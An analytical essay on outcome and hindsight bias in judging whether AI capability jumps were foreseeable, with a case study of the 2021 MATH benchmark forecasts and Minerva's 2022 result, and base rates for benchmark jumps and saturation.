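Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. It can lead people to judge a decision unfairly even when they agree on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated the bias by telling participants the probabilities. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

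Baron and Hershey had only 20 participants in that experiment, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated it with 692 people and found large effects, from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

Suppose a government agency estimates a 10% chance of a jump in AI capability and reasonably decides that an expensive precaution is not worth buying at that probability. Every reviewer agrees that the evidence supported 10%. The decision is equally good whether or not the jump happens. If reviewers rate it lower only when the jump happens, a better probability estimate will not correct their mistake, because they already agree that the estimate was sound.

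### When it is rational to change the estimate

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew things the reviewer doesn't. Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), arguing that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational.

Hedden gives two reasons. The first is that a reviewer rarely has all the evidence that people had at the time. Evidence supports truths more often than falsehoods, so if something happened, the missing evidence probably pointed towards it. The second is that even a reviewer who has all the evidence can find it hard to tell how strongly it supports a conclusion. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer and the other gives 0.001.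 If an exposed person turns out to have the cancer, the first version is probably correct.

The same reasoning works with less extreme numbers. Say a reviewer has read everything available before a jump and can't decide whether it supported a probability of 20% or 60%. The reviewer thinks each equally likely, for an average of 40%. The jump then happens, which is three times as likely if 60% was right. The probability that 60% was right is now

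(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

and the reviewer's new average is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The reviewer should raise the average from 40% to 50%. If the jump had not happened, the same calculation would have lowered it to 33%. Reviewers who accept the first adjustment also have to accept the second when a predicted jump does not happen.

Hedden does not claim that every hindsight shift is rational. People can shift too far, or shift because they want to feel that they understood events all along. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists often recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument and design their studies with them in mind, and that ample evidence of real bias remains. Fischhoff, in a later essay, *Hindsight bias*, says that the tasks were meant to separate the bias from what people learn from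 an outcome.

They do this only in part. When Fischhoff's students guessed what others had answered, they had the same passage as those others, so Hedden's point about missing evidence does not apply, but his point about the strength of the evidence does. The Before groups gave the average ending a probability of 25%, and a rise of 10.8 points would be rational for someone who thought the right figure was equally likely to be 9% or 41%. That much doubt is not absurd after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. Fischhoff also gave most of the After groups false endings, which would mislead even a perfect reasoner.

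A memory study by Fischhoff and Beyth gives stronger evidence of distortion. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. Using the outcome as a clue to a forgotten estimate is reasonable, but if people had weighed that clue correctly, their errors would have averaged out.

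Bias and learning can also occur together. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found in 2023 that people who showed hindsight bias after learning some facts also made better estimates about new cases, according to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, an attempt to replicate their work. A reviewer who revises their judgement after learning of a jump may therefore be partly right to do so and still revise it too far.

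### Outcomes as evidence in court

Courts have the same problem when they judge a decision after an accident. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that they should consider outcomes more often than they do. An outcome is relevant if it is more likely under one side's story than under the other's. For example, a toaster's explosion is some evidence that the toaster was dangerous. To judge whether someone decided badly, Wittlin compares how likely the outcome was after a bad decision with how likely it was after an acceptable one. The ratio of these probabilities gives the strength of the evidence.

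That comparison needs adjusting for forecasts, because a careless forecaster doesn't cause AI to improve the way a careless manufacturer causes explosions. But careless forecasters probably give low probabilities to more events that then happen. Suppose events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time when the forecaster is careful and 15% of the time when the forecaster is careless. If one of these events happens, the odds that its forecaster was careless triple. If one forecaster in five is careless, the probability of carelessness rises from 20% to 43%. That justifies a closer look at the forecaster's reasoning, but the forecaster was still more likely careful than not.

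The outcome matters more when the reviewer can't see what the person being judged saw. Wittlin discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a US case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. The majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide what kind of movement the officer had seen and whether to believe him.

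If an AI laboratory claims that its unpublished results showed no sign of a coming jump, the jump is some reason to doubt the claim, and a reviewer should ask for the results. The jump is a much weaker reason to doubt an outside forecaster who relied on published papers, because the reviewer can read the same papers.

### How far a jump should move the estimate

The example with 20% and 60% follows a general rule. Let m be the reviewer's average estimate of the probability that the evidence supported, and let v be the variance of that estimate, a measure of how unsure the reviewer is. If the jump happens, the average should rise by

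v / m

In the example, both possibilities are 0.2 from the average, so v is 0.2² = 0.04. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.1, or ten percentage points. The rule assumes that the probabilities the evidence supports are calibrated.

The table shows how the adjustment depends on the reviewer's uncertainty. In each row, the reviewer starts by considering the listed possibilities equally likely, and they average 40%.

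| What the evidence may have supported | Average if the jump happens | Average if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% or 50% | 42.5% | 38% |
| 20% or 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 5% or 75% | 71% | 20% |

If the evidence is public and reviewers have studied it well, the adjustment should usually be a few points. Ten points is reasonable for someone as unsure as the reviewer in the example. A much larger adjustment needs a specific justification, such as important evidence that the reviewer couldn't see. If someone had no idea what the evidence supported and later says the jump was obvious, they have learned something from the outcome that they could not have known beforehand.

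Learning that a jump happened can change a reviewer's yes-or-no verdict on whether it was foreseeable more than it changes their average estimate of the probability that the earlier evidence supported. Suppose a jump counts as foreseeable if the evidence supported a probability of at least 20%, and the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the evidence supported 10% or 30%. If the jump happens, the average rises only from 20% to 25%, but the probability that the jump was foreseeable rises from 50% to 75%. Reporting that probability would be more informative than a firm yes.

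The rule applies only to an estimate made without knowing the outcome. Reviewers who know that a jump happened have probably already raised their estimates, by an amount they can't observe. If they then add v / m, they count the outcome twice. They should add nothing, and try to find out what someone who didn't know about the jump would have estimated.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to write forecasts down before the event. A dated record would have prevented the memory errors in the study of Nixon's trips. It should include the forecaster's reasons and the facts that seemed most important, because knowing the outcome also changes which facts people consider relevant. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote out their reasons, so reviewers don't have to rely on the participants' memories. However, a record shows only what people believed, not what the evidence supported.

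Telling reviewers to watch out for hindsight bias doesn't work. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct earlier perspectives might reduce the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which people did no better when urged to try harder or offered rewards.

Arguing for other outcomes is more promising. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a mild version in the flood trial, where the judge asked some students to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. This made almost no difference, as 56.0% of those students held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others at the trial. In the studies where this method had worked, participants had to state reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results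 for a different jury instruction. The evidence is inconsistent, but it takes little effort to have a reviewer write the best case that progress would have been slow, using only sources from before the cutoff.

Hedden warns that such methods could make judgements worse by removing a rational shift along with the bias. This is a reason to keep the reviewer's estimates from both before and after writing the opposing case. If the two are far apart, the verdict depends heavily on which arguments the reviewer has in mind.

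The most direct solution is to ask people who don't know what happened, as Fischhoff did with the Before group. Reviewers could give them the evidence available at the cutoff and ask for a probability. For trials, Wexler and Schopp proposed having jurors judge negligence before they learn the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but doubted that anyone could hide the accident from a jury.

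Judges who don't know the outcome are hard to find in AI. By late 2026, almost everyone who can assess technical evidence about AI knows that it has won Olympiad gold. Such judges are easier to find for obscure benchmarks, but the question itself can hint at the outcome, since people rarely ask about jumps that never came. Reviewers can reduce this problem by also asking about jumps that people predicted but that did not happen. They also need a fixed rule for choosing the evidence, such as including every paper on a benchmark up to the cutoff, because someone who knows the result may choose the papers that pointed to it.

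### Language models as ignorant judges

A language model whose training data end before the event seems well suited to judging without knowledge of the outcome, provided it is reasonably good at forecasting. Reviewers can ask it the same question many times, with different evidence.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79.2% of the time, but it was right only 49.1% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six models tended to guess dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's guesses were 9.5 months late on average, and those of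 the older GPT-4o were almost three years late.

A failure by one of these models to predict a jump is weak evidence that the jump was unforeseeable, because the models underestimate the pace of progress. Their poor scores may also partly reflect the questions, many of which are about very specific findings, since GPT-5.4 did about equally badly on advances from before its cutoff, which could have been in its training data. Before using a model as a judge, reviewers would have to measure its accuracy on similar questions about AI, including some about jumps that never happened. Newer models may forecast better, but their later training cutoffs make them unsuitable for judging older events. Judging a 2022 jump without hindsight would require a model trained only on data from 2021 or earlier, and those models were poor at reasoning.

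A successful prediction would be stronger evidence that the jump was foreseeable, provided the model really did not know the result. Later information can leak in through several routes:

- Developers may continue training a model on newer material after the cutoff they state for its main training data.
- A search limited to pages published before a certain date can return pages that someone has since edited.
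- The question may contain a name, a score or a detail that nobody would have asked about without knowing the result.

To limit some of these leaks, Wu and colleagues checked publication dates across several sources and used an AI system to remove questions with obvious clues. They also compared models with no web search, with search restricted to information from before the cutoff, and with unrestricted search. Access to that earlier information improved the forecasts but did not make them reliable.

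Reviewers can also ask the model about other events from shortly after its stated cutoff. If it describes them correctly, its training data probably includes the jump too. If it can't, the jump may still have leaked into the data, because a famous result is more likely to leak than an obscure one. Copies of web pages saved before the cutoff are safer than a live search with a date filter, and a model's prediction should count for more if it cites evidence in those pages that a reviewer can check.

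## Which signals were available: the MATH benchmark, 2021 to 2022

Anyone who wants to estimate what probability the earlier evidence supported needs a good record of that evidence. Reviewers often collect it backwards, starting from the jump and tracing the papers that led to it. Almost any jump looks foreseeable that way, because the papers that led nowhere never get into the file. A safer procedure is:

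1. Fix the evidence cutoff before collecting anything.
2. List every relevant item with the date it became available, including items that gave reasons to expect slow progress.
3. Sort the items by access: public, obtainable with effort (for example, by testing a model that anyone can rent) or private to a laboratory.

The second step guards against a problem that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter described in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack in 1941. In Wohlstetter's terms, a signal is evidence that points to what is going to happen, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. American officials had many signals of the attack, but they also had many reports that suggested other targets, and the two became easy to tell apart only afterwards. So a reviewer should label each item as a reader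 would have understood it at the time. A good argument that progress would be slow was evidence for slow progress, even if it later turned out to be noise.

### Four forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened a contest on Hypermind, a crowd forecasting site. For each of four benchmarks, entrants gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, both of which the 2022 tournament also used. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model recognises what happens in a video, and Adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can classify images altered to fool it.

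The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

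If the intervals were sound and the four results independent, the chance that two or more would fall outside is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052

or about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both depend on language models, so they aren't independent. If they always missed together, the chance would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or about 11%. Neither figure is damning. However, this test treats a result just outside an interval the same as one that is nowhere near it, and the MATH result was nowhere near. According to Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

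### What anyone could read by September 2021

The contest closed at the end of September 2021, so that is the latest possible cutoff. For someone who entered in August and never returned, the cutoff is the day they entered.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark and which Steinhardt co-wrote, was by far the most relevant document. It reports scores for several sizes of the language model GPT-2 after extra training on mathematics. A model with 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without the extra training, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

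It is easy to reconstruct roughly how they got this number. Making GPT-2 15 times larger added 1.5 points. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 22 more such steps, and

1.5 × 10⁹ × 15²² ≈ 10³⁵

The exponent is very uncertain. The test set has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about a third of a point, and the true gain per step could plausibly have been 0.6 to 2.4 points. At 2.4 points per step, the estimate falls to about 10²⁵ parameters. That is still tens of trillions of times more than GPT-3 had, so the conclusion that size alone would not solve MATH was much more certain than the estimate itself.

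That conclusion was conditional, though. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains would need new algorithms. Someone forecasting in August 2021 therefore had to estimate the chance that researchers would find and publish such improvements within ten months, and the paper gave mixed clues about that:

- Extra training on mathematics helped about as much as making the model 15 times larger.
- Writing out a solution before answering hurt. It lowered the largest GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes derailed the later steps. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might help once models became more reliable.
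- Even when a model received the entire worked solution except for the final answer, it gave the right answer only about 40% of the time.

Reviewers also need to check which version of a paper they have. A later version of the MATH paper compares the extra training to a 130-fold increase in model size, which makes mathematical data look like a much better way to get high scores. It also reports that adding text from a mathematics question-and-answer site slightly lowered the score, which suggests the opposite. That version cites research from August 2021, so people who entered the contest early that month can't have read it.

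Other public papers gave reasons for optimism. Kaplan et al. (2020) and Henighan et al. (2020) published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data or computing power. Henighan et al. also found that large models could solve nearly all of a set of computer-generated mathematics exercises that were easier than MATH. Gururangan et al. (2020) showed that further training on a field's own texts makes a language model better in that field. In July 2021, Chen et al. showed that a model does better at writing programs if it generates many attempts and the attempts are then filtered.

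A forecaster could have combined the ideas in these papers into a method: train a large model on a lot of mathematical text, have it write many solutions to each problem, and find a way to choose between them. But nobody had shown that this would work on MATH, and in the only published test on MATH, having models write out solutions had lowered their accuracy.

### What the following nine months added

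The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on web pages and scientific papers rich in mathematics raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, reaching 50.3%. This majority voting works because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

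Of the 43.4 points that Minerva gained over the old record, 24.8 came from training on mathematical text, 16.7 from voting and only 1.9 from the larger general model. The split would be somewhat different if Google had added the ingredients in another order, and both the voting and the 33.6% score without it relied on the model writing out its steps. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger general models would not be enough by themselves.

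The smallest Minerva had about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and scored 25.4% with voting. A score above 20% therefore did not require a larger model than those that existed in 2021. Nobody knew this in 2021, so it can't count against the forecasters, but it shows how much a change of method could achieve without any increase in size.

Most of what researchers learned about methods came after the contest closed. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of several answers to school word problems. Late that year, Nye and colleagues found that models could do longer calculations if they wrote down intermediate results. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues got large models to reason in steps by showing them a few worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting in March.

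A score of about 20% that Cotra calls unpublished was also unavailable at the cutoff. It is apparently the 19.1% that Lewkowycz and colleagues report for davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model. They measured it themselves through OpenAI's paid service for outside developers. Once that model was available, anyone with an account could have done the same. Testing it on 200 randomly chosen problems would have given the score to within about five or six points, enough to show that the published record of 6.9% was badly out of date.

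This table lists the evidence by date, with the reading that seemed natural at the time:

| Date | Evidence | Natural reading for MATH | Access | By the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Scaling laws | Faster progress | Public | Yes |
| 2020 | Training on a field's own texts helps | Faster | Public | Yes |
| March 2021 | MATH scores barely rise with model size | Slower | Public | Yes |
| March 2021 | Writing out solutions lowers MATH scores | Slower | Public | Yes |
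| March 2021 | Mathematical training is worth a 15-fold larger model | Faster | Public | Yes |
| July 2021 | Many attempts plus filtering helps with programs | Faster | Public | Yes |
| October 2021 | Verifiers help with school word problems | Faster | Public | No |
| Late 2021 | Writing down intermediate results helps | Faster | Public | No |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | Faster | Public | No |
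| March 2022 | Majority voting | Faster | Public | No |
| By June 2022 | OpenAI's model scores 19.1% on MATH | Faster | Obtainable with effort | No |
| Before publication | Minerva's results | Much faster | Private to Google | No |

Without its last two columns, the table looks like a steady build-up to Minerva, with ten items pointing to faster progress and two to slower. Only four of the ten were available at the cutoff, along with both items pointing to slower progress. Those two were direct results on MATH, while three of the four pointing to faster progress came from other tasks. Counting items isn't a good way to weigh them, but it shows how much the case for a jump changes with the date.

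Someone at Google who knew Minerva's score in mid-June 2022 would have had no excuse for still forecasting 12.7%. In a later round of forecasting, one participant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before it was public. A reviewer who compares forecasters should find out whether any of them had access to unpublished results.

### What one day did to the score

According to Steinhardt, Google released the Minerva result on the day the forecasts resolved. Cotra dates the paper to 29 June, one day earlier. If the forecasts had resolved on 28 June, the best published score would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

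The choice of deadline also has a large effect on a logarithmic score. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance to a score below 10%, 68% to a score between 10% and 20%, and 2% to anything higher. The penalty would be 1.7 bits with a deadline of 28 June and 5.6 bits with the real deadline, even though the forecaster's understanding of AI is the same in both cases.

Measuring the error in time gives a result that doesn't change if the contest's deadline moves by a day or two. The forecasters' median was 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, so they expected a score of 50% in about May 2025. That score came almost three years early. For benchmarks where a single paper can multiply the record by seven, a reviewer should either use dates or check how the score would change with several nearby deadlines.

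Under the terms quoted in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), a score counted only if a published paper or a laboratory's official announcement reported it. The forecasters were therefore predicting when laboratories would publish, which is harder than predicting what their models could do. OpenAI's model could already score 19.1% when the official record was still 6.9%.

### Were the forecasters simply bad?

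A poor forecast is weak evidence about what was foreseeable if the forecasters weren't trying or couldn't enter what they believed. Steinhardt considered several explanations of this kind.

One factor was that the prizes were too small to justify reading a dozen technical papers. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 over the four years, which Steinhardt calculated as about $20 per participant for each yearly question. The prizes grew for later years, so only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022. That covered six questions, four on benchmarks and two on computing power. An even split would give $500 for the MATH question, or about $8 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

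Hypermind's software may also have contributed to the misses, because it limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had ranked first on another forecasting site, described how this affected his forecasts in a reply to Steinhardt's review. On MATH, he had not reached the limit, though he would have put more weight on high scores if the software had let him combine several curves. He was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that the limit had kept the result outside his 90% interval. So the software may explain some of the MMLU miss but very little of the MATH miss.

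To check the crowd's forecast, Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. They earned a high hourly rate and could enter any distribution. They forecast MATH accuracy for 2026, and the 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. They would presumably have found that score far more surprising for 2022. This is the best evidence that low pay and clumsy software were not the main problem with the crowd's forecast.

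Steinhardt's own expectations were lower still. In 2021, he was surprised that the crowd expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He suspects the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than he did. That is plausible, but his evidence is thin. It is mostly his students' impressions and a remark by someone who thought MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He had no forecasts from other researchers to check.

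These people also didn't form their views independently. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, Steinhardt had helped write the MATH paper, and anyone who looked into the question would have found that paper's warning about 10³⁵ parameters. Several skilled people reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, so it is hard to argue that any competent person would have expected 50%. Their agreement doesn't show that they reasoned well, since they could all have made the same mistake.

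In *Personal Forecasting Retrospective*, Lifland (2022) thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to language models. He also thinks he gave too little weight to how often scores on new language benchmarks rise fast. He finished 70th of 146 in that year's contest, slightly above average, which suggests that most entrants made similar errors.

The MATH problems were public in 2021, so almost anyone could also have spent an afternoon checking how hard they were. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Matthew Barnett reported that he had downloaded the problems and found that many, perhaps most, needed only routine methods. He thought the students who scored between 40% and 90% may have been short of time, since they had an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. But Barnett commented in November 2023, when models had already done well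 on MATH, and by then the problems may have looked easier than they would have before. Someone could test this by asking mathematicians who don't follow AI to rate a sample of the problems.

### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting the scores for June 2023. They listed reasons why Minerva had done well and estimated how much each possible improvement might add. For example, Lewkowycz and colleagues had estimated that a smaller Minerva produced at least one correct and properly reasoned solution in 256 attempts for at least 68% of the problems. With majority voting, the model answered only 43.4% correctly, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could add as much as 25 points.

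The group then compared this list with the trend. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate they would reach 85% by June 2023. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an initial large gain, Steinhardt cut the rate to 60% of its earlier value and got 71%. He also allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. After he adjusted slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's forecast, his median was 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

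| Benchmark | Steinhardt's median | Hypermind's median | Result in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The results were at Steinhardt's 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's crowd was about as close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU, and this time it had less excuse. MMLU covers 57 subjects. DeepMind's model Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the 19 scientific and technical ones. Taking the better model for each group of subjects would already give

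67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

The median forecast for a year later was 72.5%, lower than what two existing models could score together. Steinhardt had pointed this out on his blog in July, and the contest stayed open until mid-August.

Two good forecasts don't prove that Steinhardt's method works. He also had an easier task than the forecasters of 2021, because Minerva had provided a working recipe whose parts he could try to improve one by one. But people could have used most of the same kinds of reasoning a year earlier. Listing the methods nobody had yet tried on MATH would not have led anyone to predict 50%, but it would have made 20% look too low as an upper limit.

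### The number, the intervals and the updates

If "foreseeable" means having a probability of at least 20%, a score of 50% by June 2022 was not foreseeable from the evidence of September 2021. Someone had to train a very large model on far more mathematical text than anyone had used for this, get it to benefit from writing out its steps, find a good way to choose between its answers, and publish before July. Missing the exact number was therefore excusable. But Samotsvety's forecast implied a chance of about 25% that the best score in 2026 would be above 50%, so on their reading of the evidence, a score that high was foreseeable within five years.

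The narrow intervals are harder to defend. Suppose a forecaster in September 2021 thought there was only a 15% chance that someone would find a much better method in time. If someone did, the forecaster expected the score to be equally likely to land anywhere between 10% and 60%. If nobody did, it would stay below 20%. This forecaster would give a 12% chance to a score above 20% and have a 90% interval that reaches about 43%. A result of 50.3% would still have surprised them, but much less.

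That calculation needs only information available at the time. MATH was six months old, researchers had tried only a few methods on it, and its creators had said that progress depended on new ones. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, similarly argued in a comment on Steinhardt's review that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. Evans acknowledged that he was saying this in hindsight, and expecting forecasters to give 80% that much probability does seem too demanding. But an upper limit near 20% made sense only if it was nearly certain that no new method would work well, and the evidence did not support that. Sound reasoning would have avoided this part of the miss, although entrants had little reason to put in much effort when they stood to earn about $8.

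The entrants could not revise their 2022 forecasts after September 2021, so only people who kept relying on those forecasts can be faulted for failing to update. Two results gave them good reason to stop. On 8 December 2021, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. By the spring, majority voting had raised PaLM's score on school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Anyone who knew of these results in April 2022 should have given a MATH score above 20% a substantial probability, even though the official record had not changed. A score of 50% by the end of June would still have been very unlikely.

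The clearest failure to update came after Minerva. In the first round of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where most forecasts dated from around July, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Google had just published Minerva's score of 50.3%. The result was only days or weeks old, and some superforecasters may have run out of time, but a quick search would have found it. By October they had raised their forecasts.

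## How often benchmarks jump or saturate

The MATH forecasters of 2021 could not have known which new method would succeed, but they could have asked how often benchmark records jump for any reason. That frequency is a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If one record in five jumps in a typical year, forecasters should give a jump a substantial probability on every benchmark, even when they can't think of a cause. If only one in a thousand does, a forecaster who gave a jump almost no probability did little wrong.

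### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden breaks in 38 technological trends, from ship sizes to explosives. It measured each break by how many years ahead of the earlier rate progress had jumped. If a quantity that had grown by two units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the break is 95 years.

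Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and was equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. One of the most extreme was the atomic bomb, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per unit weight of explosive. These frequencies are loose upper bounds, because the researchers picked trends they thought were likely to contain jumps.

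They also concern much bigger breaks than the ones people argue about in AI. A score of 50% on MATH came almost three years before the crowd expected it, but the study counts only breaks of ten years or more. By that standard it found no break in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012. The study is therefore a good reason to excuse someone who didn't expect a century of progress overnight, but it provides little evidence about how often progress arrives three years early.

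The size of a break also depends on the trend line. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster.

### Jumps in benchmark records

Benchmarks are a closer reference class. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 curves of best scores in language and vision by shape. Scores grew steadily in 460, rose early and then flattened in 378, and stagnated and then shot up in 241 (22%).

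A forecaster needs the chance of a leap within a given period. Suppose that a typical record covers three years and that a leap is equally likely at any time. The chance of one within ten months, roughly the horizon of the first MATH forecast, is then

1 − (1 − 0.22)^(10/36) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. It would be 10% if records covered two years and 4% if they covered five. These figures are rough, and some of the 241 leaps may have been small in absolute terms. But a 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance above its upper end. If a leap has a 7% chance, the upper end should be at a score that only a leap could reach. The MATH forecasters' upper limit near 20% therefore looks too low even to someone who knows nothing about mathematics or language models.

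A leap is more likely on at least one of several benchmarks than on any particular one. The 2021 contest covered four benchmarks, and if each had an independent 7% chance of a leap, the chance of at least one was about 25%.

Ott and colleagues published their 22% after the contest closed, so nobody could have cited it there, but individual precedents were available. In 2016, Chu, Wang and colleagues raised the best score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 7.3% to 49% within months of its release. They treated the task as reading comprehension and chose a word from the passage. Like MATH, LAMBADA was a new language benchmark with very low scores until someone applied a better-suited method.

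### How soon benchmarks saturate

A benchmark can go from too hard to too easy quickly, even without a leap in capability. Models took less than eighteen months to score above the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). MMLU lasted longer. Its best score was 43.9% in 2020, 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which puts the practical ceiling at about 93% because some questions contain errors.

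Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

A saturation value of 0.7 or more counts as high. By this measure, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant. New benchmarks saturate often enough that a forecaster should take the possibility seriously from the start.

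Two features of the index make the "nearly half" figure less reliable. The index can be high when all the best models do equally badly, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. It also treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87% on 5,000 questions, the index is 0.73, which counts as saturated. With the full 5,000 questions in the formula, it would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level, out of five levels, although their ranking changed little.

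*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler test, whether any model has scored at least 80%. Models had reached that score on 27 of 52 benchmarks. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, which leaves only two older ones. That suggests few benchmarks go long without a model reaching 80%, but models have also had less time to reach it on the newer ones. An estimate of how long benchmarks last would need each one's release date and the date a model first reached 80%. It would also have to include the benchmarks where no model had done so, counting them as having lasted at least until the data were collected.

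### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the scale. Percentage points are a poor scale near 0% and 100%. A model that goes from 5% to 10% solves twice as many problems, and one that goes from 90% to 95% makes half as many mistakes, but going from 50% to 55% changes little. Log-odds take this into account. For a score p, they are

ln(p / (1 − p))

The first two gains are each worth 0.75 on this scale and the third only 0.20. The table compares some of the gains discussed so far:

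| Record | Rise | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, 2016 | 7.3% to 49% | 41.7 | 2.5 |
| MATH, to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 43.4 | 2.6 |
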